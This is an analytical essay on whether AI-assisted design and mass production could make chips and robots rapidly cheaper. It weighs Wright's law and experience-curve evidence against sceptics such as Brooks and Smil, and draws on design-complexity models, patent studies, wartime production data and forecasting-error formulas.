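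A chip takes so long to design that AI methods change before it is ready. Engineers therefore can't design a chip and an AI model together, and much AI runs on processors originally developed for graphics. Mirhoseini argues that if design were fast enough, engineers could fit each generation of chips to the models that will run on it. The same money would then buy more useful computing, which would help produce better AI, and that AI could design the next chip sooner.

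Goldie also wants companies to be able to order a custom chip without employing hundreds or thousands of designers. This could lower costs in a way that Wright's law doesn't account for. Design is a fixed cost, so it adds a lot to the cost of each chip when a company needs only a few. If AI made design cheap, custom chips would be worth ordering in much smaller numbers.

Faster design shortens only part of the cycle, though. Suppose a chip takes 24 months to design and 12 months to manufacture and test. If AI makes design four times as fast, cutting it to six months, the whole cycle falls from 36 months to 18, which is only twice as fast. Even instant design would make the cycle only three times as fast. A shorter cycle also doesn't change the returns to research. The industry could complete more cycles, but each could still bring less improvement than the last.

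### From chips to robots

Davidson and Hadshar apply the same reasoning to robots that build robots. If the cost of making a robot halves, the same stock of robots and equipment can make twice as many robots a year. Each halving of cost therefore doubles the growth rate.

The time needed to double the stock of robots is proportional to the cost of a robot, so under Wright's law, with a learning rate of 20%, each doubling takes 20% less time than the one before. If the first doubling took a year, the next would take about ten months and the fifth about five months. A higher learning rate brings acceleration more quickly, but any rate above zero is enough to produce it, which helps to explain why Davidson and colleagues are most confident about the production loop.

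Davidson and Hadshar don't have a trustworthy experience curve for robots, so they rely on their comparison with other sectors. The last column below shows what has to double.

| Sector | Doublings needed to halve cost | What doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Computer and other hardware | 1–2.5 | Units produced |
| Other industries, mostly electrical | 2–5 | Units produced |
| Chemicals | 1–10 | Units produced |
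| Energy | 2–10 | Units produced |
| Robots (ARK's figure) | 1 | Units produced |
| Whole economy | 3 | Research spending |
| Agriculture | 2–10 | Research spending |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | Research spending |

By one estimate, the stock of robots will probably double one to five times before its growth rate doubles. This estimate treats Moore's law as an outlier.

The table mixes two measures. The figures for the whole economy, agriculture and Moore's law come from the economists Bloom and colleagues (2020), who compared progress with cumulative research spending. The 0.2 for Moore's law means that performance doubled five times for each doubling of research. Lafond and colleagues found a learning rate of 44% for transistors, which implies about 1.2 doublings of units produced for each halving of cost, six times the 0.2 for Moore's law. Both figures describe progress in chips, and they differ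 so much largely because the number of transistors has grown far faster than research spending.

Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge the mixture in a footnote and defend it. They assume that total robot research doubles each time the number of robots doubles, because twice as many robots provide twice as many opportunities to collect data and run experiments. If so, it makes no difference which of the two we count.

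This is reasonable for a future in which robots and AI do most of the research, but before then research and the number of robots could easily grow at different speeds. If research grew by only 41% each time the number of robots doubled, a sector that needs three doublings of research would need six doublings of robots. On the other hand, AI might do ten times as much robot research before factories had made many more robots. Costs could then fall well before production grew much, which is what people who expect a fast design loop have in mind.

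Robots also need factories, machine tools and infrastructure, and Davidson and Hadshar warn that growth could stall if one of these gets cheaper more slowly and has no substitute. They also assume that people use everything the robots produce to make more robots and equipment. One of their team noted, in reply to a comment on the forum version of the essay, that people now reinvest only about 20% of output. At that share, doublings would take five times as long, though they would still get shorter if costs kept falling.

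### Would a smarter designer make the curve steeper?

All these learning rates come from industries run by humans. One reader of Davidson and Hadshar's essay argued that a superintelligence should need fewer doublings to halve costs, since it would learn faster and need fewer experiments. The author who replied thought a superintelligence would lower the cost curve once without making it steeper. If AI learned ten times as much as humans from each robot, it would reach a given cost with a tenth as many robots, but each doubling after that would bring the same percentage saving as before.

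The difference becomes large if production grows enough. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 and has a learning rate of 20%. In the third column below, designers learn ten times as much from every robot made from now on. In the fourth, they learn no more at first, but the learning rate rises to 36%, so one doubling saves as much as two did before.

| Doublings of cumulative output | Human designers | One-time shift | Steeper curve |
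|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $50,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 1 | $40,000 | $23,100 | $32,000 |
| 3 | $25,600 | $12,700 | $13,100 |
| 5 | $16,400 | $7,900 | $5,400 |
| 10 | $5,400 | $2,600 | $580 |

The one-time shift saves more at first. By the third doubling, the two robots cost almost the same, and by the tenth, the robot on the steeper curve costs less than a quarter as much as the other. A steeper curve would also speed up robots building robots, because each doubling would take 36% less time than the last, instead of 20% less.

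The objection to a steeper curve was that AI's advantage would have to keep growing. In the example above, human designers would need about a thousand times as many robots to match the cost that AI reaches after ten doublings. It is unclear why AI would learn ten times as much per robot as humans at the start and a thousand times as much later.

The reader answered that such gaps appear whenever one group gets stuck. Modern engineers can design a rope bridge that holds on the first try, while earlier builders might have needed a thousand failures. The author thought that a robot company run by ten-year-olds, the reader's earlier example, might never build a working robot. He agreed that humans might likewise reach a plateau that AI could pass, but saw this as AI staying on the same curve after humans had left it. He also accepted that AI might find better ways of doing research in general,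 as humans did when they developed the scientific method. If those improvements came gradually, they could look like a steeper curve.

Neither side had data. The reader predicted that records from individual car companies would show different learning rates, with the more capable companies on steeper curves. The author replied that companies could have different learning rates even while output grew perhaps a thousandfold (about ten doublings), because they started from different levels of technology or learned different amounts from each car. He expected their rates to converge with enough further growth. Researchers would need records in which output grew much more than a thousandfold to tell these explanations apart.

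## The view that computing is an exception

Forecasters take their rates for robots from other industries. The fastest rates come from computing, and some researchers doubt that those rates apply to machines that move things. Vaclav Smil, who writes about the history of energy and technology, argued in *Moore's Curse* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that rapid progress in electronics has raised false hopes for everything else. The doubling times below follow from the rates of improvement he calculated for various technologies over several decades.

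| What improved | Period | Rate per year | Time to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | Recent decades | 46% | 18 months |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | 5.6% | 12 years |
| Light per watt, indoor lamps | 1881–2014 | 2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel efficiency of new US cars | 1973–2014 | 2.5% | 28 years |
| US corn yields | Since 1950 | 2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbogenerators | 20th century | 1.5% | 46 years |

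Among technologies outside electronics, travel improved fastest, but it later stopped improving. A Boeing 787 cruises only a few percent faster than the 707 did in 1958.

Most of these rates describe physical performance, which often has a limit. In the coal study by McNerney and colleagues, the earliest American coal plants turned less than 3% of coal's energy into electricity. Average efficiency rose more than tenfold in 80 years, then stayed at about 32 to 34% for the next 50, partly because the steam cycle in current designs has a theoretical limit of around 46%. A robot's gearbox has a similar limit, since it can't deliver more power than it receives, but it can become cheaper without becoming more efficient. Smil writes that costs have also mostly fallen by 1.5 to 3% a year, but his only example is the energy used to make steel, which fell by 1.7% a year. His figures are therefore better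 evidence about how slowly machines improve than about how slowly their prices fall.

### Why a circuit can shrink and an arm can't

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who ran a large laboratory at MIT and founded Rethink Robotics, offers a physical explanation for the difference. Brooks (2017) calls the habit of expecting every technology to improve like computer chips "exponentialism". He has a commercial interest of his own, since his current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and investors have asked him why it makes them when humanoids will soon do the work.

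A digital circuit only has to register whether a current is flowing. If engineers halve the number of electrons in the current, it is still either flowing or not, so the circuit does the same job with less material. Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots* (2025), estimates that engineers managed about 22 such halvings, a roughly four-million-fold reduction.

Better design doesn't change the weight of the box a robot arm has to lift. Halving the arm's length, width and thickness would cut its weight to an eighth, but it would also cut its strength to a quarter, because strength depends on cross-section. Brooks guesses that today's machines might be four times as large as they need to be for the loads that people lift. That would eventually allow a fourfold cut in price, which he contrasts with forecasts of robot labour for pennies an hour.

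A fourfold cut would still matter a great deal. Suppose the cost of a humanoid falls from $50,000 to $12,500. With a learning rate of 20%, that would take a little over six doublings of cumulative production, from 30,000 robots to about two million. If each robot worked the 40,000 hours in RethinkX's example, it would cost 31 cents an hour before electricity and repairs. That is three times RethinkX's target for 2045, but far below wages in rich countries.

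Brooks's limit also depends on price falling in proportion to size. That assumption is reasonable for the steel and copper in a robot, but they are a small part of the cost. A 60-kilogram humanoid that costs $50,000 costs more than $800 a kilogram, many times the price of either metal. Much of the difference is the cost of precise parts, assembly, testing and development, and a company could reduce all of these costs without making the arm smaller.

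The same scaling makes a low price for a half-size humanoid a poor guide to what a full-size one will cost. A robot twice as tall, with the same proportions, weighs eight times as much, and its legs may need to be proportionally thicker to carry the extra weight.

### How exponential trends end

Brooks lists three ways an apparently exponential trend can fail. Engineers may reach a physical limit, customers may stop wanting more, or the process may never have been exponential. One of his examples is a trend he once extrapolated himself. In his 2004 MIT Technology Review column *The Other Exponentials*, he noted that the storage in a $400 iPod had doubled from 10 to 20 gigabytes in a year. If this continued, he wrote, people would carry 20 million gigabytes in their pockets 20 years later.

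Storage kept doubling until 2007, when $400 bought 160 gigabytes. By then an iPod could hold almost anyone's music collection, and customers had little reason to pay for more. Ten more doublings would have given about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the largest iPod on sale that year held 128 gigabytes.

Demand for robots is less likely to run out so soon, because there is far more work to do than there is music that people want to carry. It is also hard to predict when physical limits will take effect. Brooks wrote in 2017 that Moore's law in its original sense was ending as quantum effects began to dominate in silicon. Yet Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of AI chips was still growing quickly in 2025.

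Even in the chip industry, some trends were less regular than others. According to Kevin Kelly's blog The Technium, Moore tracked many measures, including the number of transistors made, the cost of each, the number of pins and the speed of the logic, but only the number of components per chip formed a neat curve. People who cite Moore's law as a model for robots are therefore relying on an unusually regular trend.

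Brooks also points out that factories keep equipment for decades, which limits how quickly they buy replacements. He has seen factory PCs still running Windows 3.0, released in 1990. One large maker of factory controllers told him it aims for three software upgrades every twenty years. If robot buyers are as cautious, cumulative output will double more slowly than in forecasts based on price alone.

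### Cheap robots without skilled hands

The forecasts of cheap robot labour depend on humanoids being able to do a person's work. Brooks, in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), argues that current training methods won't achieve this, because companies such as Tesla and Figure train their robots largely on video of people doing tasks, which shows how hands move but doesn't record what they feel.

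He describes a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden, in which a woman took a match from a box and lit it in seven seconds. After an anaesthetic numbed her fingertips, she fumbled repeatedly and took about four times as long, even though she could see the matches and still had feeling in the rest of her hand.

Brooks argues that AI learned to handle speech and images with the help of technology that engineers had already developed to record and transmit them, and that no such technology exists for touch. He expected it to be more than ten years before anyone profitably deployed humanoids with even minimal dexterity. Scientific American reports that Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, had said a few months earlier that the problem was only a few years from being solved.

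One reader replied that sceptics had once argued, similarly, that a machine couldn't master language without experience of the things words refer to. Brooks admits that the success of language models astonished him. But the same reader noted that those models learned from an internet's worth of text, and nobody has a comparable record of skilled handling of objects. If Brooks is right, hardware could become cheap long before robot labour does.

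### Why connected parts slow the fall in cost

A robot's parts also depend on one another more than a chip's do. A stronger motor in a humanoid's knee, for example, weighs more, so the leg needs a stiffer frame and the battery has to supply more power. A larger battery then adds to the load on the knee.

McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, built a mathematical model of how such connections affect costs. A product in the model has n components, and its cost is the sum of theirs. Changing any component changes the costs of d components in total, counting the first. Each attempt to improve the product has four steps:

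1. Pick a component at random.
2. Find the d components whose costs depend on it, including itself.
3. Draw a new cost for each of them at random.
4. Keep the new versions if their combined cost is lower than before, and otherwise discard them.

A second number, γ (gamma), measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance that a random new version costs less than c is proportional to c raised to the power γ, at least when c is small. A higher γ makes very cheap versions rarer.

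The simplest case is a single component with γ equal to 1. If its cost is a tenth of the maximum, one new version in ten will be cheaper. A successful change halves the cost on average, but then only one version in twenty is cheaper still. Each halving therefore takes about twice as many attempts as the last.

With d connected components, the new versions have to be cheap in combination. Each time the cost halves, the chance of finding an improvement falls by a factor of 2 to the power γd. In a product with γ = 1 and d = 6, it becomes 64 times smaller. Averaged over many attempts, the cost c changes like this:

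dc/dt = −K × c^(γd + 1)

Here t is the number of attempts and K is a constant. After many attempts, the solution approaches a power law:

c(t) ∝ t^(−1/(γd))

This has the same form as Wright's law. If attempts rise in proportion to cumulative production, the exponent b in Wright's law is

b = 1/(γd)

When γd is 1, each doubling of attempts halves the cost. When γd is 3, each doubling cuts the cost by about 21%, which is close to the learning rate of many real products.

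Suppose two products each cost $50,000 after 1,000 attempts, and γ is 1 for both. Each change affects two components in the first product and six in the second.

| Attempts so far | Loosely connected (d = 2) | Tightly connected (d = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 10,000 | $15,800 | $34,100 |
| 100,000 | $5,000 | $23,200 |
| 1,000,000 | $1,600 | $15,800 |

The tightly connected product needs a million attempts to become as cheap as the other is after 10,000. The model counts attempts instead of sales, so it applies naturally to AI that designs machines. Such an AI could try many more designs than engineers do, but a tenfold increase in total attempts would cut the cost of the tightly connected product by only 32%, compared with 68% for the other.

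The number of parts in a product doesn't affect its long-run rate of improvement. A product with thousands of parts can improve quickly if each change affects only a few of them.

In most real products, some components have more connections than others. McNerney and colleagues show that in such products, the slowest component to improve determines how fast the whole product improves in the long run. A component can improve through a successful change to itself or to another component that affects it. It is most likely to improve through the change that affects the fewest components. If even that change affects many, the component gets cheaper slowly and eventually makes up most of the product's cost. A product with one such bottleneck may barely improve for a long time and then suddenly become much cheaper.

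*Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (Basnet and Magee, 2016) draws on the engineer Daniel Whitney to explain why the parts of a machine tend to be more tightly connected than those of a chip. Chips mainly carry information, while machines carry power. To transfer as much power as possible, engineers have to match the part that sends it to the part that receives it, so they can't freely redesign one without the other. They also make single parts do several jobs to keep the machine from getting too big, and they may spend much of the design effort on side effects such as heat.

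All this fits the slow progress of machines, but it doesn't prove that connections are the cause. McNerney and colleagues suggest testing this by mapping the connections in real products and comparing them with the products' cost histories, but they don't carry out the test. They also warn that γ is hard to measure separately, so researchers might not be able to tell whether a machine improves slowly because its parts are tightly connected or because each part is hard to improve.

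### Rates for 1,757 technologies

Smil chose his examples by hand, so his critics could say he picked slow ones. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, tried to cover the whole US patent system. They took about five million patents granted between 1976 and 2015 and grouped those that shared both a US patent class and an international one. This gave 1,757 technologies with at least 100 patents each, covering 97% of the patents.

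They then calculated each patent's centrality, meaning how often it lay on a chain of citations connecting other patents. Earlier research had found that technologies with more central patents improve faster, possibly because they benefit more from advances elsewhere. Singh and colleagues fitted this relationship to 30 technologies with long records of measured performance and used it to estimate rates of improvement for the rest. On their scale from 0 to 1, an increase of 0.1 in a technology's average centrality nearly doubles its estimated rate.

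The table gives some of their estimates, with doubling times calculated from their exponential formula.

| Technology | Estimated improvement per year | Time to double performance |
|---|---|---|
| Managing client-server networks (the fastest) | 228.8% | 4 months |
| Software for monitoring and controlling engines | 175.9% | 5 months |
| Semiconductor devices | 42.6% | 1.6 years |
| Average of all technologies | 19.2% | 3.6 years |
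| Combustion engines | 14.0% | 5 years |
| Batteries and fuel cells | 13.3% | 5.2 years |
| Electric motors | 8.8% | 7.9 years |
| Handheld cutting and drilling tools | 2.8% | 25 years |

Only 201 of the technologies, about 11%, improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues use for integrated circuits. More than half of those 201 are in computing and communications. Over 60% of all technologies improve by less than 12.5% a year.

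These results support the view that computing is unusual, but they don't give a clear rate of improvement for robots. The patent class that includes robot manipulators also covers hand tools and workshop equipment. That class and one for furniture and household goods together account for 32 of the 134 technologies that improve by less than 5% a year. The slow technologies that Singh and colleagues describe from the manipulator class are things like tool handles and nail guns, not robots or machine tools.

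Electric motors are a better guide to a robot's body. Over 20 years, performance improves about sixfold at 8.8% a year and nearly 1,500-fold at 36.5%.

The estimates are for performance, not price. They also assume that each technology improves at a constant rate, so they can't show whether AI will speed up that improvement. The highest estimates are the least certain. According to Basnet and Magee, measured rates ranged from 3 to 65% a year, so an estimate of 176% is far above any rate in the data used to fit the formula.

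Singh and colleagues also checked whether technologies with more patents improve faster, using the number of patents as a rough measure of research effort. Patent counts explained only about 2% of the variation in improvement rates. Electric motors had more than 20,000 patents and still improved slowly, which is a reason to doubt that a large increase in research done by AI would make motors improve like chips. But a comparison between technologies doesn't show what would happen if research on one of them suddenly increased tenfold, and keeping chips improving at their historical pace has taken a growing research effort.

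Slow progress in the past also doesn't mean that only production can lower costs. Singh and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Jeffrey Funk and Magee as evidence that research and development plays an important role that simple experience curves don't capture. If the same is true of actuators, laboratories could find better materials or manufacturing methods before robot sales rise sharply.

### Things that became cheap without shrinking

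Solar panels are the best reply to Brooks. A panel can't shrink like a transistor because it needs a large surface to catch sunlight. Yet measured as in Smil's table, the solar capacity a dollar buys grew by about 14% a year between 1956 and 2013. Smil lists solar cells among the products that benefited from smaller electronic components, but a smaller panel would produce less power. Lithium-ion cells also became much cheaper, even though a battery needs enough material to store the required energy.

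Solar panels have become much cheaper without becoming millions of times smaller, but they are simpler than robots. A panel repeats the same cell many times and has no moving parts, so engineers can change one feature without redesigning a whole machine. If production is a reasonable proxy for attempts, the learning rates given earlier imply that γd is about 1.2 for transistors and 2.6 for solar modules. A robot with a learning rate of 10% would have a γd of about 6.6.

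Small drones are more like robots, since they combine motors, batteries, sensors and control software. But a lighter drone needs less power to stay in the air, so the maker of a camera drone can shrink the camera and then the motors and battery too. A warehouse robot has to move boxes whose size its maker can't change, so its motors and battery must stay powerful enough for that load.

Making some equipment larger lowers costs. Basnet and Magee cite a 1974 study that found that doubling the size of a blast furnace reduced costs by about 40%. Larger machines could similarly lower the cost of making robot parts, even if the robots stayed the same size.

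### Changing the design and the job

McNerney and colleagues suggest that engineers could speed up a product's improvement by reducing the connections between its parts. A robot maker could put the motor, gearbox, sensor and electronics of each joint into one standard module. If the module's mounting and weight stayed the same, engineers could improve the gearbox without redesigning the leg. Going by Whitney's argument, the drawback is that separate modules tend to be heavier than parts that do several jobs. A robot on wheels can carry the extra weight more easily than one that has to balance on two legs.

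People can also change the job to suit a simpler machine. Brooks describes how the makers of soft shipping packages and of suction grippers adapted their products to each other, so that robots could pick up parcels without fingers. He expects many future robots to have wheels, simple grippers or a single arm, although people will still call them humanoids. Costs might then fall because designers abandon the human shape, and forecasts for today's humanoids would not account for that.

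Better designers could also make the cost curve steeper, not just shift it once. The model assumes that designers choose new versions at random, and McNerney and colleagues accept that an intelligent designer who understands science and past designs should do better. They also say that γ depends partly on how effective inventors are. If AI lowered γ from 1 to 0.5 in the tightly connected product, each doubling of attempts would cut the cost by 21% instead of 11%. However, the model gives no reason to expect AI to have this effect.

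A robot's control system is a form of computing, and it can improve while the motors stay the same. The estimates for engines were 14% a year for the engines themselves and 176% for the software that monitors and controls them. Even if the second figure is too high, the gap may be large. Better control can sometimes replace a mechanical part. Older versions of Digit, a humanoid made by Agility Robotics, stored energy in fibreglass springs as they walked. A commenter on Brooks's essay, who seems to work for the company, said that control had improved enough for powered joints to imitate the springs.

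Software also affects the cost of each task. If better software doubled a robot's speed, each task would cost half as much, even if the robot's parts cost the same. Software could keep lowering the cost until the robot moved as fast as its motors and grippers allowed.

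## Whether producing more is what makes things cheaper

People who forecast cheap robots often assume that making more of them lowers their cost. Individuals do get faster with practice, as psychologists found when they timed people rolling cigars and reading inverted text. But a product can also get cheaper because suppliers sell better components or a laboratory finds a cheaper material. If that is why robot costs have fallen, a company that doubles its output won't get the saving that Wright's law predicts.

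### How false learning arises

Nordhaus (2014), in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change*, warns that experience curves can mislead people who use them to model progress. Suppose robot makers learn nothing from production, and their costs fall 5% a year only because other industries supply better motors and chips. Meanwhile, cumulative output grows 25% a year (both rates are in natural logarithms). Output then doubles every 2.8 years, and costs fall about 13% with each doubling. Plotting cost against cumulative output gives a perfect experience curve with a learning rate of 13%, even though none of the fall in cost came from producing more robots.

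Suppose a government trusts this curve and buys enough robots to raise output growth to 50% a year. Wright's law predicts that costs will fall 10% a year, so a $50,000 robot should cost $18,400 after ten years. It will actually cost $30,300, the same as if the government had done nothing.

Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, set out Nordhaus's model for the general case, where some of the learning may be real. Let a be the yearly fall in cost from outside causes and b the true exponent in Wright's law. Demand grows at a rate d for reasons unrelated to price, and rises by ε percent for each 1% fall in price. A regression of cost on cumulative output alone then gives

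estimated b = (a + b × d) / (d + a × ε)

With a = 0.05, d = 0.2 and ε = 1, a true learning rate of 13% (b = 0.2) looks like 22% (b = 0.36). If a is zero, the estimate is correct however strongly buyers respond to price. So in this model, buyers' response to cheaper robots inflates the estimated learning rate only if costs are also falling for reasons other than increased production.

Some real products look like the first example. In their study of 51 products, Lafond and colleagues found that the costs of these four fell at almost the same yearly rate. The learning rates are calculated from their estimates of b.

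| Product | Yearly fall in cost | Yearly growth of cumulative output | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isopropyl alcohol | 3.9% | 2.3% | 69% |
| Titanium dioxide | 3.7% | 3.1% | 56% |
| Beer | 3.6% | 14.6% | 15% |
| Wind turbines | 3.8% | 35.7% | 5% |

Makers of isopropyl alcohol are unlikely to learn 14 times as much from a doubling of output as makers of wind turbines. Outside progress of 3 to 4% a year in all four industries would explain the table more simply. Part of the gap also comes from how Lafond and colleagues estimate production from before their records begin, which raises the learning rates of slow-growing products.

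These four products are hand-picked, though. Across the whole set, products whose output grew fastest, such as transistors and hard disks, also tended to get cheaper fastest. Wright's law predicts this, but the same pattern would appear if falling prices attracted buyers.

Including both time and cumulative output in the regression usually fails to separate their effects, because cumulative output grows so steadily that its logarithm is almost a straight line against time. The regression can then attribute nearly all of the fall in cost to either one. When Nordhaus added a time trend to his regressions, some estimates of b changed more than tenfold.

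### Tests of forecasting accuracy

If regressions can't separate the two causes, comparing how well each law forecasts costs might. Nagy and colleagues did this for their 62 technologies, using 10 to 39 years of annual records for each. For each of many past years, they fitted each law to the data available by then and compared its forecasts with the costs that followed.

They tested six formulas: Wright's law, the generalised Moore's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a formula in which cost depends only on annual output, one that combines annual and cumulative output, and Nordhaus's combination of time and cumulative output. Nordhaus's formula fitted past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it from the comparison. Time and production may still both matter, but short annual records probably contain too little information to estimate their effects separately.

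The formula based on annual output tests for economies of scale, the savings a maker gets from running a bigger operation. Unlike savings from experience, these can disappear if output falls. This formula made worse short-term forecasts than the others, so cumulative output seems to add information. But the difference was small, and Nagy and colleagues conclude that economies of scale are probably important too.

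Wright's law performed only slightly better than the others. The difference between the laws was about a tenth as large as the differences between products, so whether robots resemble solar panels or beer matters more to a forecast than which law is used. Even with over 30 years of data on solar power, the uncertainty was large. Nagy and colleagues used Moore's law to forecast that electricity from home solar systems would cost 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2030, with a typical error range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

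Lafond and colleagues fitted Wright's law and Moore's law to six years of data at a time and forecast costs up to 20 years ahead. For Wright's law, they used the actual production figures for those later years, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. Even so, its forecasts were only slightly better than those from Moore's law. The two sets of forecasts usually erred in the same direction and by similar amounts.

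The two laws agree whenever output grows steadily, so a law can forecast well while being wrong about the cause. Such a law is most likely to fail when somebody deliberately changes how fast production grows, as the largest robot forecasts assume will happen.

### When a war determined demand

To separate the effects of time and experience, economists need cases where production rose and fell for reasons unrelated to cost. The Second World War provides many. In 1940, price was one of twelve criteria American officials considered when they placed military contracts. By March 1942 they had cut the list to three, which put speed of delivery first and left out price.

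Ford started making the M-20 armoured car in May 1943, reached a peak of 400 a month by September, and had cut production sharply by the following spring. The labour needed for each car kept falling even after Ford cut production. Economies of scale can't easily explain that, but either experience or the passage of time could.

Lafond and colleagues assembled three sets of wartime data to estimate how much producing more and the outside trend each contributed to the fall in cost. The learning rates in the table are calculated from their estimates of b, and the last column gives the share of the fall in cost that remains after subtracting the outside trend.

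| Data | Learning rate, ignoring time | Learning rate, allowing for time | Share due to experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour per unit, 152 series for aircraft, ships and vehicles | 16% | 14% | 67% |
| Unit costs of 523 military products | 7% | 4% | 40% |
| Contract prices, seven branches of the War Department | 12% | 7% | 46% |

They conclude that experience and outside progress contributed about equally to the fall in costs. *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* (2022), the journal version of the study, reaches the same conclusion. Once they allowed for experience and outside progress, monthly output had a negligible effect on costs.

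This is the best evidence that extra production lowers costs. It also shows how much a simple experience curve can exaggerate the saving. At the rates for contract prices, ten extra doublings of output would cut costs by 73% if we ignored outside progress, but by 52% if we allowed for it.

The estimates are less secure for prices than for labour. When Lafond and colleagues let each branch of the War Department have its own time trend, the effect of experience on contract prices disappeared, although the uncertainty was too large to rule out their original estimate. Results also varied a lot between products. Mishina found that productivity at Boeing's B-17 plant stopped rising when production slowed, the opposite of what happened with Ford's armoured car.

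Wartime factories also differ from robot companies, which keep changing their designs. Boeing largely froze the B-17's design after building only 134 of the 6,981 it made. Lafond and colleagues also had no monthly figures for research, so some of what they attribute to experience could be the result of research that grew along with output.

### Cranes and cracked hulls

Gains from new machinery can also be mistaken for gains from experience. American shipyards built 2,580 Liberty ships, cargo vessels of a standard design, and economists came to treat them as unusually clean evidence of learning. A 1965 study by Rapping found that each doubling of a yard's cumulative output raised production by 11 to 34%, after allowing for the passage of time. But Rapping had no good data on equipment, so he used the number of berths where ships were assembled, which hardly changed.

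Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, found better records for Calship, a large yard in Los Angeles. Its first Liberty ship took 1.73 million hours of labour and its last about 475,000. But the yard's initial berths and supporting facilities made up only a third of its eventual investment. The government paid for a bigger prefabrication plant and more automatic welding after workers had started 19 ships, and for larger cranes that could lift bigger prefabricated sections after they had started 50. The stock of equipment grew closely in step with cumulative output, so a regression that left it out would attribute labour savings from the new equipment to experience.

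Faster building also lowered quality. More than a tenth of the Liberty fleet developed fractures, some of them disastrous, partly because the yards paid welders extra for fast work. Ships built with less labour were more likely to crack. The early ships were also a poor baseline for measuring improvement, because workers began them before the yards were finished. Thompson estimates that low productivity on the first dozen or so ships could explain perhaps half of the measured improvement.

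Thompson argues that every major investment at Calship was an immediate response to an unexpected increase in orders. This is his reply to the objection that managers knew which equipment to ask for only because they had built ships without it. In 1997 he concluded that equipment, lower quality and other changes explained nearly all of the gain. In the more cautious 2001 journal version, he reports that the estimated learning rate is sensitive to the data on equipment, and that part of the gain came at the expense of quality.

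Even if Thompson's stronger conclusion is right, large orders still reduced the labour in each ship, because they justified buying the equipment. But the yard needed new cranes as well as practice, and the cranes cost money. Labour per ship fell 73% between Calship's first Liberty ship and its last, while the cost to the government fell only 29%, from $3.8 million to $2.7 million. A robot maker that automates its factory could likewise cut its labour much more than its total costs. It could also buy the machinery early, without waiting for output to double several more times.

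### Who learns from whom

Robot forecasts are usually based on the whole industry's output, but a company may learn little from robots that its rivals make. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, measured this for DRAM, the main memory chips in computers. Using firms' quarterly records for seven generations of chips between 1974 and 1992, they found an average learning rate of 20%.

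That is much lower than the 38% that Lafond and colleagues estimated for DRAM. Their series covers 37 years and many generations of chips, so part of the difference probably comes from moving to new generations rather than making more of the same chip.

Irwin and Klenow found that a firm learned three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a chip made by another firm. A firm can still learn more from its rivals in total, because together they make so many more. If the same ratio held for robots, a company that made a tenth of the industry's robots would learn three times as much from its rivals' production as from its own, because they would make nine robots for each one it made. A company with a quarter of the market would learn equally from both.

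Learning spread between firms in different countries as much as between firms in the same country. If the same is true of robots, American makers would benefit from Chinese production, and a government that subsidised its own makers would also help their foreign rivals.

Learning carried over less reliably from one product to the next. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of DRAM helped with another in only two of seven cases. But Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that learning carried over pervasively between generations of EPROMs, another type of memory chip. It is unclear which result applies better to robots. If a company makes 50,000 robots as five successive models of 10,000 each, and nothing it learns carries over, it finishes each model with the experience of only 10,000 robots. If everything carried over, the last robot would cost 40%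 less, assuming a learning rate of 20%. The actual saving is probably somewhere in between, since a new model often keeps some of the old one's joints and software.

*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning curve in chip factories to deliberate work on yield, the share of chips that come out usable, and not simply to the volume produced. It also finds that a company loses some of this knowledge when it transfers a new process from the place where engineers developed it. The finding about yield gives some support to the view that AI will speed up the fall in costs, because AI could do more of that work with the same number of chips. However, engineers still need production runs to find out what goes wrong.

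Economists have little recent evidence on these questions. *Industrial Policy, International Spillovers, & Semiconductors*, a 2025 presentation, describes Irwin and Klenow's work as the last rigorous evidence on learning in chip making, and notes that the industry has changed significantly since. That seems unfair to other studies from the 1990s, but it is a good reason not to assume that AI processors have the same 20% learning rate as memory chips from 1992.

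### Forecasting from three or four years of data

A new product has a short history, and small random changes in its cost can throw a forecast far off. Farmer and Lafond derived a formula for the size of these errors under the generalised Moore's law, and Lafond and colleagues showed that it also applies to Wright's law if output grows steadily:

expected squared error = σ² × (τ + τ²/m)

The error is measured in the logarithm of cost. σ is the typical size of a year's random change, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of year-to-year changes in the data, so four years of data give an m of 3. The first term comes from random changes in future years. The second comes from getting the trend wrong, and it grows with the square of τ because the same mistake repeats every year.

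Suppose σ is 0.1, between the values for wind turbines (0.05) and solar modules (0.145). The table shows the 95% range around a forecast that a robot will cost $20,000 in ten years.

| Years of data | 95% range |
|---|---|
| 3 | $4,400 to $91,000 |
| 4 | $5,500 to $73,000 |
| 11 | $8,300 to $48,000 |
| 41 | $10,000 to $40,000 |

Even these ranges are too narrow for a new product. They assume that we know σ, which we can't estimate well from three or four years of data. They also assume that good and bad years occur at random, when they tend to come in runs. If we use Wright's law and production starts growing twice as fast, the second term becomes four times as large. With four years of data, the true cost could then be about ten times higher or lower than the forecast.

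The early trend may also be misleadingly steep. *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle* finds that learning in DRAM was faster early in a product's life. The first robots may cost a lot because their maker hasn't finished its factory, as happened with the first Liberty ships. These forecasting studies also mostly cover products that researchers already knew had improved, and a new robot may not improve as those products did.

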